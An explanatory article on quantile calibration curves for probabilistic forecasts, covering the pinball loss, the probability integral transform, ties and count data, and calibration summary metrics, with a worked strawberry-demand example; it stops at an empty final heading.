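# Calibration curves for predicted quantiles

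## What does a quantile forecast promise?

A quantile forecast gives a value for an uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature or next month's sales, and the probability that the outcome will not exceed that value. It is one kind of probabilistic forecast, which *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) describes as a probability distribution over future quantities or events. A point forecast gives only a single best guess. Weather services, central banks and financial risk managers use probabilistic forecasts, and many machine-learning models now produce them. A quantile calibration curve compares quantile forecasts with actual outcomes by plotting, for each stated probability, how often the outcome fell at or below the predicted value.

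A grocer orders strawberries each evening for the next day. Some customers go without if the order is too small, and fruit rots if it is too large. A best guess of 100 kilograms is little help, because the right order depends on how far demand might stray from that guess. A model might instead predict that tomorrow's demand will be between 50 and 150 kilograms, with every value equally likely. (A realistic forecast would have a hump in the middle, but a flat one keeps the arithmetic easy.) This forecast is a *predictive distribution*. Its *distribution function* F(y) gives the probability that demand Y will be at most y. Here, F rises linearly from 0 at 50 kilograms to 1 at 150, so F(80) = 0.3.

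A *quantile* is found by inverting the distribution function F. For a probability τ, called the nominal level, the τ-quantile q_τ is the smallest value y for which F(y) reaches τ. The grocer's 0.1-quantile is 60 kilograms, the 0.5-quantile (the median) is 100 and the 0.9-quantile is 140. A *prediction interval* is the range between two quantiles. In this example, demand should fall between 60 and 140 kilograms with probability 80%. Some models predict only a few quantiles rather than the full distribution.

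Whoever issues a predicted quantile is committed to the equation

P(Y ≤ q_τ) = τ.

The equality should hold exactly for quantities that vary continuously. For counts, such as loaves of bread, the distribution function rises in jumps, so the probability on the left may have to be somewhat larger than τ.

We need many days of data to check whether the equation is true. If demand comes to 145 kilograms one day, it has exceeded the predicted 0.9-quantile, but the forecast gave that a 10% probability, so that day alone doesn't show the forecast was wrong. We can combine days even though the predicted value changes, because demand should have the same 90% probability of being at or below the predicted 0.9-quantile each day. Over 200 days, this should happen on about 180. The observed frequency is the share of days on which it does happen.

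Philip Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) gives an example of how strong such evidence can become. A forecaster states a median each day for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, and 80% of the temperatures turn out to be above the medians. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each temperature had a one-half chance of being above its median, whatever the earlier results, because the forecaster already knew those results when stating the median. The outcomes were therefore like independent tosses of a fair coin, and the probability of 80 or more heads in 100 tosses is below one in a billion. The argument doesn't require repetition under constant conditions, so it applies to weather and strawberries as well as to dice.

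### The pinball loss

Models commonly learn quantiles by minimising a penalty called the *pinball loss*. The method goes back to Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, who started from the fact that the quantiles of a plain sample solve a simple minimisation problem, and carried the problem over to linear regression. For an outcome y and a predicted value q, the loss is

- τ × (y − q) if the outcome is at or above the prediction,
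- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below it.

At τ = 0.5, predictions that are too low or too high by the same amount receive the same penalty. At other levels the penalties differ. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026), which applies the method to satellite estimates of forest height, gives the example of τ = 0.2, where the penalty is 0.2 for predicting a metre too low and 0.8 for predicting a metre too high. The model should err more often in the direction with the smaller penalty, which in this example means predicting too low.

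The true quantile minimises the expected loss, and List (2021), in *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss*, proves it in two lines. Raise the prediction q by a tiny amount. With probability F(q) the outcome lies below it, and the loss grows at the rate 1 − τ. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome lies above it, and the loss shrinks at the rate τ. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

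The slope of the expected loss is negative where F(q) is below τ and positive where F(q) is above τ, so the expected loss is smallest at the τ-quantile, where F(q) = τ.

For the grocer at τ = 0.9, a kilogram of unmet demand costs 0.9 and a kilogram left over costs 0.1. If the flat distribution from 50 to 150 is correct, the expected losses are these:

| Predicted value (kg) | Probability that demand is at or below it | Average unmet demand (kg) | Average left over (kg) | Expected pinball loss |
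|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 130 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 32.0 | 5.0 |
| 140 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 4.5 |
| 150 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 |

A model that takes the weather and the day of the week as inputs can predict a different quantile for each combination, and the same argument holds for each one. But the argument concerns the expected loss under the true distribution, which nobody can compute. Training minimises the average loss over a finite sample instead, and *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) points out that this does not guarantee the true quantile. The predicted quantiles therefore need to be checked after training.

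### Calibration and sharpness

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The grocer could easily achieve it by sorting last year's daily sales, finding the amount that demand exceeded on one day in ten, and giving that amount as the 0.9-quantile every evening. As long as this year resembles last year, demand will stay at or below that amount on 90% of days. But because the forecast ignores the weather and the day of the week, the grocer will throw away fruit every wet Tuesday and often run out on sunny Saturdays.

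Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, illustrate this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, a number μ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome then comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Here μ stands for everything a forecaster could know in advance, such as the present state of the atmosphere. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the correct distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of the outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The climatological forecaster's 50% and 90% prediction intervals covered 51.3% and 90.7% of the outcomes, and the ideal forecaster's covered 51.2% and 90.0%. The two were almost equally well calibrated, but the climatological forecaster's 90% intervals were 4.65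 units wide, while the ideal forecaster's were only 3.29.

The two differ in *sharpness*, the concentration of the predictive distributions. Unlike calibration, which also depends on the outcomes, sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it before any outcome arrives, for instance as the average width of the prediction intervals. It has no value by itself, since anyone can issue narrow intervals that miss. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose that forecasters maximise sharpness *subject to* calibration.

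In finance, the long-run forecaster can do damage. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, simulated 8,000 returns on an asset whose volatility rises and falls over time. They estimated the overall distribution of returns from the first 4,000 and used that same distribution as the forecast for each of the rest. Their histogram for checking calibration was "almost perfect", but the forecasts did not depend on whether the market was calm or turbulent, which is most of what a risk manager wants to know.

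The long-run forecast is not quite useless. Meteorologists use the long-run distribution as a reference that any serious forecast ought to beat, and no honest forecast can be sharper when nothing known in advance bears on the outcome. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, treat the long-run forecast as ideal relative to an empty information set. The problem with the grocer's fixed order is that the grocer had a weather report available and did not use it.

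### Why a good score does not prove calibration

Since the pinball loss is smallest at the true quantile, it is tempting to take a low average loss as proof that the quantiles are right. The inference fails because the loss also falls when forecasts become better informed. The same goes for the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), the usual score for a whole predictive distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

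where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels τ from 0 to 1, so whatever the pinball loss mixes together, the CRPS mixes too.

Gneiting and Resin split the average score into parts:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast. Discrimination is how much the forecasts would improve on that score after recalibration, and miscalibration is how much worse they score without recalibration. Forecasts with enough discrimination can score well overall despite considerable miscalibration.

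In the simulation with μ, the expected pinball loss at τ = 0.9 is 0.1755 for the ideal forecaster and 0.2482 for the long-run forecaster. Suppose a third forecaster knows μ but always gives μ + 0.84 as the 0.9-quantile. That value is too low, because outcomes stay at or below it only 80% of the time. Yet this forecaster's expected loss is 0.1958 (miscalibration of 0.0203, less discrimination of 0.0727, plus uncertainty of 0.2482), well below that of the perfectly calibrated long-run forecaster. For many purposes this ranking is sensible, because the third forecaster's quantiles are more informative and a user could correct them by adding a constant. But a user who relies on the stated 0.9 level will see outcomes exceed the forecast twice as often as expected.

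Real forecasts can show the same pattern in milder form. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind energy centre in the US Pacific Northwest. The simplest method built its distribution around the latest observed speed, and its 50% and 90% intervals covered 50.9% and 89.2% of outcomes. The most elaborate method also used data from nearby weather towers, and its intervals covered 51.2% and 88.4%, slightly further from 50% and 90%. Yet its CRPS was much better, at 0.97 metres per second against 1.20, chiefly because its 90% intervals averaged 5.31 metres per second wide, against 7.51. The CRPS is a good guide to which forecast to prefer, but whether a forecast's stated probabilities hold needs a separate check.

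### The origins of the check, and the data it needs

The check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which Gneiting and colleagues trace back at least to Karl Pearson in 1933. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed it as a test of forecasts, within an approach that judges forecasters only by the forecasts they issued and the outcomes that followed. Diebold and colleagues brought it into economics and finance. They argued that no ranking of two wrong forecasts suits every user, since one user may care about the average and another about the extremes, but the true distribution is best for everybody. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a forecast is correct before asking who will use it. The 2007 paper by Gneiting and colleagues then showed that flawed forecasters can pass the check, since its long-run forecaster and two other flawed ones all had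 PIT histograms that looked essentially flat. The paper added sharpness to the assessment.

All of this assumes outcomes that the model did not see in training. The reason lies in the slope formula for the pinball loss. On a training sample, the slope of the average loss is the share of observations at or below the fitted quantile, minus τ, and minimising the loss brings that slope as near to zero as the sample allows. Koenker, looking back on the work with Bassett, notes that any linear quantile regression with a constant term therefore splits the training observations in approximately the proportions τ and 1 − τ by construction. The grocer could regress strawberry sales on fifty columns of lottery numbers and still get a calibration curve close to the diagonal, as long as the curve used the same days as the regression. On new days, too many outcomes would typically fall below the low quantiles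 and above the high ones, because the regression had fitted accidents of the old data.

Dawid's remedy, called "No peeping" in the lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, is to forecast each observation before anyone has seen its value. The name "prequential" joins "predictive" and "sequential". Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data and trains on the rest, also keeps an observation out of its own forecast. But Dawid points out in *Prequential Analysis* that under cross-validation two observations can each contribute to the other's forecast, while in a strict time order only the earlier one can contribute to the later one's. For the grocer, following Dawid's rule means fitting the model on past seasons and drawing the curve from days that came afterwards.

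## How is a quantile calibration curve drawn?

The curve is drawn by counting. It uses n outcomes that were not in the model's training data, each with predicted quantiles at several nominal levels.

1. Choose the levels, such as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.
2. For each outcome and each level, write down 1 if the outcome was at or below the predicted quantile and 0 if it was above.
3. For each level, average these ones and zeros over all the outcomes. The average is the observed frequency at that level.
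4. Plot the observed frequency (vertical axis) against the nominal level (horizontal axis), and add the diagonal for comparison.

sktime's *plot_calibration*, a function in a Python library for time series, follows this recipe. The example in its documentation uses five levels (0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9) and twelve monthly airline passenger figures from 1951. With twelve outcomes, the observed frequency can only be a multiple of 1/12, so the points at 0.1 and 0.9 could not lie exactly on the diagonal however good the forecasts were.

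When a model predicts a full distribution, the curve can use any number of quantile levels. *Parity Calibration* (Chung, Rumack and Gupta, 2023) used 100. Using more levels makes the curve look smoother but adds no evidence, because the number of outcomes stays the same.

### A worked example

Suppose the grocer's model again predicts a flat distribution each evening, from 50 kilograms below its median to 50 above. The median changes with the weather and the day of the week. The table gives ten days of forecasts and sales, and its last column gives the PIT, the predictive distribution function evaluated at the outcome. On day 1 the distribution ran from 50 to 150 kilograms and demand was 112, so the PIT was (112 − 50)/100 = 0.62.

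| Day | 0.1-quantile | 0.5-quantile | 0.9-quantile | Demand (kg) | PIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 140 | 112 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 50 | 90 | 130 | 48 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 70 | 110 | 150 | 155 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 60 | 100 | 140 | 81 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 120 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 110 | 150 | 190 | 198 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 100 | 140 | 180 | 113 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 50 | 90 | 130 | 117 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 34 | 0.04 |
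| 10 | 70 | 110 | 150 | 153 | 0.93 |

Demand was at or below the 0.1-quantile on two days (2 and 9), at or below the median on five (2, 4, 5, 7 and 9), and at or below the 0.9-quantile on every day except 3, 6 and 10. The curve therefore has the points (0.1, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.7). The observed frequency is above the nominal level at 0.1, so the predicted 0.1-quantiles were too high, and below it at 0.9, so the predicted 0.9-quantiles were too low. Ten days are far too few to conclude that the model is miscalibrated at either level.

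### The curve as the distribution of the PIT

The same curve can come straight from the last column. If the predictive distribution function F is continuous and strictly increasing, an outcome y is at or below the τ-quantile exactly when F(y) is at or below τ. Day 1's demand, with a PIT of 0.62, was below every predicted quantile from level 0.62 upwards and above all the lower ones. The observed frequency at any level τ is therefore

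p̂(τ) = (number of outcomes with PIT ≤ τ) / n,

which is the cumulative distribution of the PIT values. In the example, the full curve starts at zero and jumps by 0.1 at each of the ten values: 0.04, 0.08, 0.23 and so on up to 0.98. The three points found by counting all lie on this staircase. If the forecasts are right, each PIT value has probability τ of being at most τ, so the staircase should follow the diagonal.

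Many authors show the PIT values as a histogram instead. When the total area is scaled to 1, the height of each bar is the average slope of the curve across that bin. The grocer's curve climbs by 0.2 between levels 0 and 0.1 (slope 2), by 0.3 between 0.1 and 0.5 (slope 0.75), by 0.2 between 0.5 and 0.9 (slope 0.5), and by 0.3 between 0.9 and 1 (slope 3). A histogram with those bins is therefore roughly U-shaped. The diagonal has slope 1 everywhere, so it corresponds to a flat histogram.

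The histogram's shape depends on where the bins begin and end. With two bins, split at 0.5, the grocer's ten values make a flat histogram because five fall on each side. The documentation of topmodels, an R package for checking probabilistic models, warns that PIT histograms often hide errors in the outer tails because each bar averages over many values. Gneiting and Resin recommend the curve partly because it needs no bins.

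The extreme tails occupy very little space on the curve. PIT values of 0.01 and 0.001 are almost on top of each other, although an outcome as low as the second was ten times less likely according to the forecast. To separate them, topmodels converts each PIT value into the corresponding quantile of a standard normal distribution, which puts these two at −2.33 and −3.09, and compares the results with those expected from a normal sample. The drawback is that the axis no longer shows probabilities directly.

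### Interval plots, swapped axes and confusing names

An *interval coverage plot* shows the nominal coverage of central prediction intervals on the horizontal axis and the share of outcomes inside them on the vertical axis. The central 80% interval runs from the 0.1-quantile to the 0.9-quantile. Its observed coverage is the difference between two heights on the quantile curve, which is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for the grocer. Whether an outcome exactly equal to the lower quantile counts as inside the interval must be decided separately. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) point out in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* that quantiles that are right at every level imply correct coverage for every interval.

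A prediction interval can have the right coverage even when the quantiles at its ends are miscalibrated. Suppose 15% of outcomes fall below the predicted 0.1 quantile and 95% fall below the predicted 0.9 quantile. Both quantiles are too high, but the interval between them still covers 80% of outcomes. A study of solar forecasts, *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025), gives this as the reason to plot each quantile level separately.

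*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes software that draws both the interval plot and the quantile curve. The interval plot is easier to read because a point above the diagonal always means that the intervals cover more outcomes than they should. On the quantile curve, such a point means that the quantile is too high, which is cautious for an upper quantile but overconfident for a lower one.

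Some plots put the observed frequency on the horizontal axis. This reflects the curve across the diagonal, so the grocer's point (0.9, 0.7) becomes (0.7, 0.9), and forecasts that were too narrow look too wide. The orientation may not be clear from the caption. Chung and colleagues, for instance, write that they plot the nominal level "against" the observed frequency, and readers differ on which of the two that puts on the horizontal axis. If the axes aren't clearly labeled, readers can identify the orientation from a staircase drawn from individual PIT values, because its jumps are vertical in the usual orientation and horizontal in the swapped one.

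The curve's name also varies. Kuleshov and colleagues call it a calibration plot, Gneiting and Resin a PIT reliability diagram, Bosse and colleagues a quantile coverage plot, and Chung and colleagues a reliability diagram. A "quantile reliability diagram", however, is usually a different plot. For a single level, it compares the predicted quantile with the actual quantile of the outcomes that followed such a prediction, so both axes are in the units of the data (kilograms, for the grocer).

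### Ties, counts and many zeros

On day 5, demand equaled the predicted median. Counting outcomes "at or below" the median gives an observed frequency of 0.5, while counting only those "below" it gives 0.4. sktime's definition includes ties, while the solar study's counts only observations smaller than the forecast. The choice hardly matters for quantities that vary continuously, because ties are rare, but it matters a great deal for counts and for quantities that are often exactly zero, such as daily rainfall.

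Suppose a bakery sells no wedding cakes on 60% of days, one on 30% and two on 10%, and a model predicts exactly these probabilities. Its predicted 0.1-quantile is zero. The observed frequency at level 0.1 is 0.6 if we count days with sales at or below the predicted quantile, and 0 if we count only days with sales below it. Neither equals 0.1, although the forecast is perfect. At level 0.8 the predicted quantile is one cake, and the two ways of counting give 0.9 and 0.6.

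For such cases, Gneiting and Resin require that the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile be at least τ and that the share below it be at most τ. (If a range of values qualifies as the τ-quantile, the first part applies to the lowest value and the second to the highest.) One can draw both curves and check that the diagonal runs between them, which requires only the predicted quantiles. The cake forecast passes, since 0.1 lies between 0 and 0.6, and 0.8 lies between 0.6 and 0.9. But this check is weak. For a quantity with three possible values, Gneiting and Resin construct a forecast that passes at every level and still has the wrong PIT distribution.

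A stricter check needs the full predictive distribution. If F jumps at the outcome y, from F(y−) just below it to F(y), the *randomised PIT* is a random number drawn evenly from between those two values:

PIT = F(y−) + U × (F(y) − F(y−)), with U uniform between 0 and 1.

A day with no cake sales gets a random value between 0 and 0.6, a day with one sale gets a value between 0.6 and 0.9, and a day with two sales gets a value between 0.9 and 1. The probability that the PIT is at most 0.3 is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, as it should be, and the probability matches the level at every other level too.

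Because the draws are random, two people with the same data will get slightly different curves. For small data sets, topmodels recommends averaging over many draws. *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data* (Czado, Gneiting and Held, 2009) proposed a version without randomness, which spreads each outcome evenly over its interval instead of picking one point in it. The result is the same as averaging over infinitely many draws.

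*The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, a tutorial for the Python forecast-checking library scores, uses a simulation to show the effect of omitting this correction. It draws 10,000 outcomes from normal distributions and replaces negative values with zero, so about half of the outcomes are zero. Each forecast is the correct distribution. When the PIT of each zero is set to F(0), the top of the jump, about 19% of PIT values fall in the highest tenth of the range, which looks like a strong tendency to predict too low. When the calculation accounts for the jump, the histogram is flat.

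### Crossing quantiles, coarse grids and pooled data

Models that learn each quantile separately can produce *crossing* quantiles, such as a median of 100 kilograms and a 0.6-quantile of 95. Demand of 97 would then be below the median but above the 0.6-quantile. No distribution function fits such a forecast, so the PIT is undefined, though the counting procedure still returns a number at each level. Occasional crossings usually don't show in the averages, which still rise with the level as they should, so crossings are worth counting separately. A common repair is to sort each forecast's quantiles into ascending order, but the curve then describes the sorted forecasts, so users need to sort theirs too.

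If a forecast consists of a few quantiles, it determines the curve only at those levels, and lines between the points are a drawing aid. If the highest predicted quantile is at 0.9, every outcome above it has a PIT somewhere between 0.9 and 1, so we can't tell from the data whether the model would have got the 0.99-quantile right. Interpolating between the predicted quantiles requires an assumption about how the probability is distributed there. When a forecast gives the distribution function at selected values of the outcome, the scores package interpolates linearly between them, and its tutorial stresses that zero must be one of those values if the distribution jumps there.

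Weather forecasts often come as an *ensemble*, a set of simulations that each give one possible outcome. Suppose an ensemble has nine members, drawn from the correct distribution. The real outcome is equally likely to fall in any of ten places: below the lowest member, between two neighbouring members, or above the highest. It will therefore be at or below the highest member 90% of the time. But if the evaluator treats the nine values as a complete distribution, the highest member is its 1.0-quantile, and the forecast appears to fail. With 100 members the distortion is small but visible in the tutorial's histogram, whose first bar is slightly too tall. *Rank histograms*, which count how often the outcome falls in each place among the members, avoid the problem.

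Pooling is harder to detect, because it can make bad forecasts look good. Gneiting and colleagues discuss an example by Hamill in which a head forecaster randomly assigns each task to one of three students. Outcomes again come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that the students know. One student adds half a unit to the mean, another subtracts half a unit, and the third uses the correct mean but a variance of 1.69. At level 0.1, their observed frequencies come to 0.217, 0.037 and 0.048. The pooled frequency is 0.101, and the pooled curve stays within 0.0032 of the diagonal at every level.

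The three students could equally be three shops, or forecasts for one, two and three weeks ahead. Drawing a separate curve for each group reveals such errors, but each curve is noisier because it uses fewer outcomes. Summary numbers also depend on whether the groups are pooled before the gaps are calculated. The average absolute gap between observed frequency and nominal level is 0.077 across the three students taken separately, but 0.001 after pooling.

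### Numbers that summarise the curve

The most direct summary is the *signed gap* at each level,

gap(τ) = p̂(τ) − τ.

The gap is positive where the predicted quantile is too high and negative where it is too low. The grocer's gaps are +0.1, 0 and −0.2. They give the same information as the curve, and neither shows how far the predicted quantile is from the correct one. A gap of −0.2 at level 0.9 could mean that the predicted quantile is too low by 2 kilograms or by 40.

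To compare many models, researchers usually want one number. Kuleshov and colleagues use a *squared calibration error*,

Σ wⱼ (τⱼ − p̂(τⱼ))²,

with all weights wⱼ equal to 1 in their experiments. For the grocer it is 0.01 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.05. Squaring discards direction and makes large gaps dominate. Since this is a sum and not an average, it also grows with the number of levels, so values from studies with different grids are not comparable. Kuleshov and colleagues mention another choice, weights proportional to the number of outcomes at or below each quantile, to reduce the influence of levels with little data. For roughly calibrated forecasts, this would make a gap at level 0.9 count about nine times as much as an equal gap at level 0.1, a strange choice for anyone who cares about both tails.

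The *probabilistic calibration error* (PCE) averages the absolute gaps over M levels:

PCE = (1/M) Σ |τⱼ − p̂(τⱼ)|.

For the grocer, PCE is (0.1 + 0 + 0.2)/3 = 0.1. With many evenly spaced levels, it approaches the area between the curve and the diagonal, which `scores` reports as the "alpha score". Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, define a family of errors that includes both this version and one with squared gaps. They note that a single number cannot show which levels are wrong. PCE also doesn't show whether the curve is above or below the diagonal, and in finite samples chance alone keeps it above zero. Chung and colleagues instead call the average absolute gap the quantile calibration error, and use "PCE" for an error in predicting whether the next value will rise or fall.

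*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) computes PCE over the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and gives its maximum as 0.5. A model reaches this maximum when all its quantiles are below every outcome, because the observed frequencies are then all zero and the gaps average (0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.9)/9 = 0.5. Quantiles that are always above the outcome give the same result. If the quantiles cross, PCE could in principle exceed 0.5. As a rough guide, the paper treats a model with a PCE below 0.05 as much better calibrated than one with a PCE above 0.15.

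To recover the direction of the error, they add the *centered calibration error* (CCE), which averages the shortfall in coverage over several central intervals:

CCE = average over s of (s − observed coverage of the central interval with nominal coverage s),

where s is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A positive value means that the intervals cover too little. For each interval, the shortfall equals the signed gap at the lower level minus the signed gap at the upper level. The grocer's 80% interval has a shortfall of 0.1 − (−0.2) = 0.3. Bosse and colleagues use a similar measure, coverage deviation, but subtract the nominal coverage from the observed one, so its sign is the opposite.

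Three extreme forecasts show how these numbers vary across the nine levels. The first gives the correct median as every quantile, as if there were no uncertainty. The second also has the correct median, but puts all its lower quantiles below every outcome and all its upper quantiles above. The third puts all nine quantiles below every outcome.

| Forecast | Gap at 0.1 | Gap at 0.9 | Squared error (sum) | PCE | CCE |
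|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty, correct median | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.60 | 0.22 | +0.5 |
| Far too wide, correct median | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.60 | 0.22 | −0.5 |
| All quantiles far too low | −0.1 | −0.9 | 2.85 | 0.50 | +0.5 |

The forecast with no uncertainty and the one that is far too wide have the same squared error and the same PCE. Their CCEs differ, but CCE is +0.5 for both the forecast with no uncertainty and the one whose quantiles are all too low, because none of their intervals contains any outcomes. CCE can also be zero when a 20% interval that contains too many outcomes offsets an 80% interval that contains too few. Adler and colleagues therefore read CCE together with interval width, and diagnose overconfidence when coverage is too low and the intervals are narrow.

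## What does the shape of the curve say about the forecasts?

The shapes are easiest to learn from forecasts with a known fault. Suppose that outcomes come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that every forecast is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The forecasts are right if m = 0 and s = 1. They are too low if m is negative, and too narrow if s is below 1. Real outcomes don't have the same mean every day, but this needn't change the curve. If the grocer's model always centres its forecast half a standard deviation below the true mean, the curve is the same whether mean demand that day is 60 kilograms or 150.

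The predicted τ-quantile is m + s·z_τ, where z_τ is the τ-quantile of the standard normal distribution (−1.28 at level 0.1, 0 at the median and 1.28 at level 0.9). With Φ for the standard normal distribution function,

observed frequency = Φ(m + s·z_τ).

For correct forecasts, the fraction of outcomes at or below the predicted τ-quantile is Φ(z_τ) = τ, so the curve is the diagonal. With m = −0.5 and s = 1, the predicted 0.9-quantile is 0.78 instead of 1.28, and only 78.3% of outcomes fall at or below it.

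| Forecasts | m | s | Observed frequency at 0.1 | at 0.5 | at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Too low | −0.5 | 1 | 0.037 | 0.309 | 0.783 |
| Too high | 0.5 | 1 | 0.217 | 0.691 | 0.963 |
| Too narrow | 0 | 0.5 | 0.261 | 0.500 | 0.739 |
| Too wide | 0 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.995 |

These are long-run frequencies, and a curve from a few hundred outcomes will wobble around them.

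When forecasts are too low, the whole curve lies below the diagonal, and when they are too high, it lies above. If the centre is right and only the spread is wrong, the curve crosses the diagonal at the median. When forecasts are too narrow, outcomes land beyond the predicted quantiles too often on both sides, so the left half of the curve lies above the diagonal and the right half below it. When they are too wide, the pattern is reversed.

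According to Bosse and colleagues, PIT histograms are usually triangular when the forecasts are biased, U-shaped when the forecasts are too narrow and hump-shaped when they are too wide. When forecasts are too low, the tall bars are on the right, because the outcomes fall high in the predicted distributions.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 models that forecast new time series without further training, and found that the 80% intervals of one model, Sundial, covered only 40% of outcomes. If Sundial's errors were normal and its forecasts correctly centred, s would be 0.41, meaning its intervals would be less than half as wide as they should be.

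### Slopes, gaps and mixed faults

Where the curve is steeper than the diagonal, the forecasts gave too little probability to outcomes in that range, and where it is flatter they gave too much. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee, 2026) calls the long-run version of this curve G. If the model gives probability p that the outcome will be at most y, the true probability is G(p). The true probability density at y is therefore the predicted density multiplied by the slope of G at p. In the example with s = 2, the slope at the median is 2, so outcomes near the centre are twice as common as the forecasts implied.

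Cucuzzella and colleagues estimate a separate G for each set of conditions and apply the method to the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts of storm intensity. A single curve drawn from all outcomes gives the same translation only on average.

The curve makes overconfidence in a tail look worse than an equal degree of underconfidence. Halving the forecast's standard deviation moves the observed frequencies at 0.1 and 0.9 by 0.161 each, while doubling it moves them by only 0.095. This is because the observed frequency at level 0.1 can fall by no more than 0.1 but can rise by as much as 0.9. Adler and colleagues saw this effect when they recalculated PCE and CCE from the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles alone. The overconfident models tended to look worse than they had across all levels, while the tail limited how underconfident the others could appear.

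Gaps also shrink towards the ends of the curve. When the forecasts are half a standard deviation too low, the gap is −0.117 at level 0.9 and only −0.024 at level 0.99, although both predicted quantiles are wrong by the same amount. For an upper quantile, it helps to compare the share of outcomes above it with the stated share. In this example, 21.7% of outcomes exceed the predicted 0.9 quantile, about twice the stated 10%, and 3.4% exceed the predicted 0.99 quantile, more than three times the stated 1%.

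Most real forecasts have more than one fault. With m = −0.5 and s = 0.5, the forecasts are both too low and too narrow, and the frequencies at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 0.127, 0.309 and 0.556. The 0.1 quantile is slightly too high because the narrowness raises it a little more than the shift lowers it, and the 0.9 quantile is much too low. The curve still crosses the diagonal, but at level 0.16 instead of at the median. In general, it crosses where z_τ = m/(1 − s).

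Applying the inverse of Φ to each observed frequency separates the two faults, since

Φ⁻¹(observed frequency) = m + s·z_τ.

If we plot these values against z_τ, the points lie on a straight line with slope s and height m at the median. Two points are enough to calculate both. If three or more points don't lie on a straight line, the outcomes, relative to the forecasts, don't have the shape of a normal distribution, and no combination of shifting and stretching will correct the quantiles.

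### Reading the two tails together

Many forecasts come with only a lower and an upper quantile. Each can be too low or too high, which gives four combinations.

| | Upper quantile too low (observed frequency below the nominal level) | Upper quantile too high (observed frequency above the nominal level) |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower quantile too low** (observed frequency below the nominal level) | Forecasts shifted down, or outcomes more skewed to the right than predicted. Lower tail underconfident, upper tail overconfident. | Forecasts too wide. Both tails underconfident. |
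| **Lower quantile too high** (observed frequency above the nominal level) | Forecasts too narrow. Both tails overconfident. | Forecasts shifted up, or outcomes more skewed to the left than predicted. Lower tail overconfident, upper tail underconfident. |

The table describes the tails reliably, but it lists only the simplest causes. For example, the forecasts with m = −0.5 and s = 0.5 belong in the cell for narrow forecasts, and both their tails are overconfident. But 12.7% of outcomes fall below the 0.1-quantile and 44.4% above the 0.9-quantile, so widening the forecasts equally on both sides would be a poor fix.

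A quantile that is "too low" in the table makes the lower tail underconfident but the upper tail overconfident. For example, the grocer's model might assign a 10% chance to demand of at most 60 kilograms when the real chance is 4%. Demand then falls in the lower tail less often than forecast, so that tail is underconfident. If the model assigns a 10% chance to demand above 140 kilograms and the real chance is 22%, demand falls in the upper tail more often than forecast, so that tail is overconfident. Shifting the whole forecast downward causes both errors, so describing the forecast as simply "overconfident" or "underconfident" will be wrong about one of its tails.

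"Under-covered" is worse, since writers can use it for opposite faults. Someone who thinks of a quantile as covering everything below it will call the lower tail under-covered when the predicted 0.1-quantile is too low, so that, say, 4% of outcomes fall below it instead of 10%. Someone who thinks in terms of prediction intervals will call the lower tail under-covered when that quantile is too high, so that, say, 20% of outcomes fall below the interval. The two uses agree at the upper end. If 78% of outcomes are at or below the 0.9-quantile, the quantile covers too little and so does any interval that ends there.

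"Underestimated" is similarly ambiguous. A lower quantile that is too low underestimates the value in kilograms but overestimates the risk that demand will be below that value. An upper quantile that is too low underestimates both the value and the risk of exceeding it. Reporting the observed frequency and the nominal level, as in "4% at level 0.1", is safer than using any of these words.

### What each error costs

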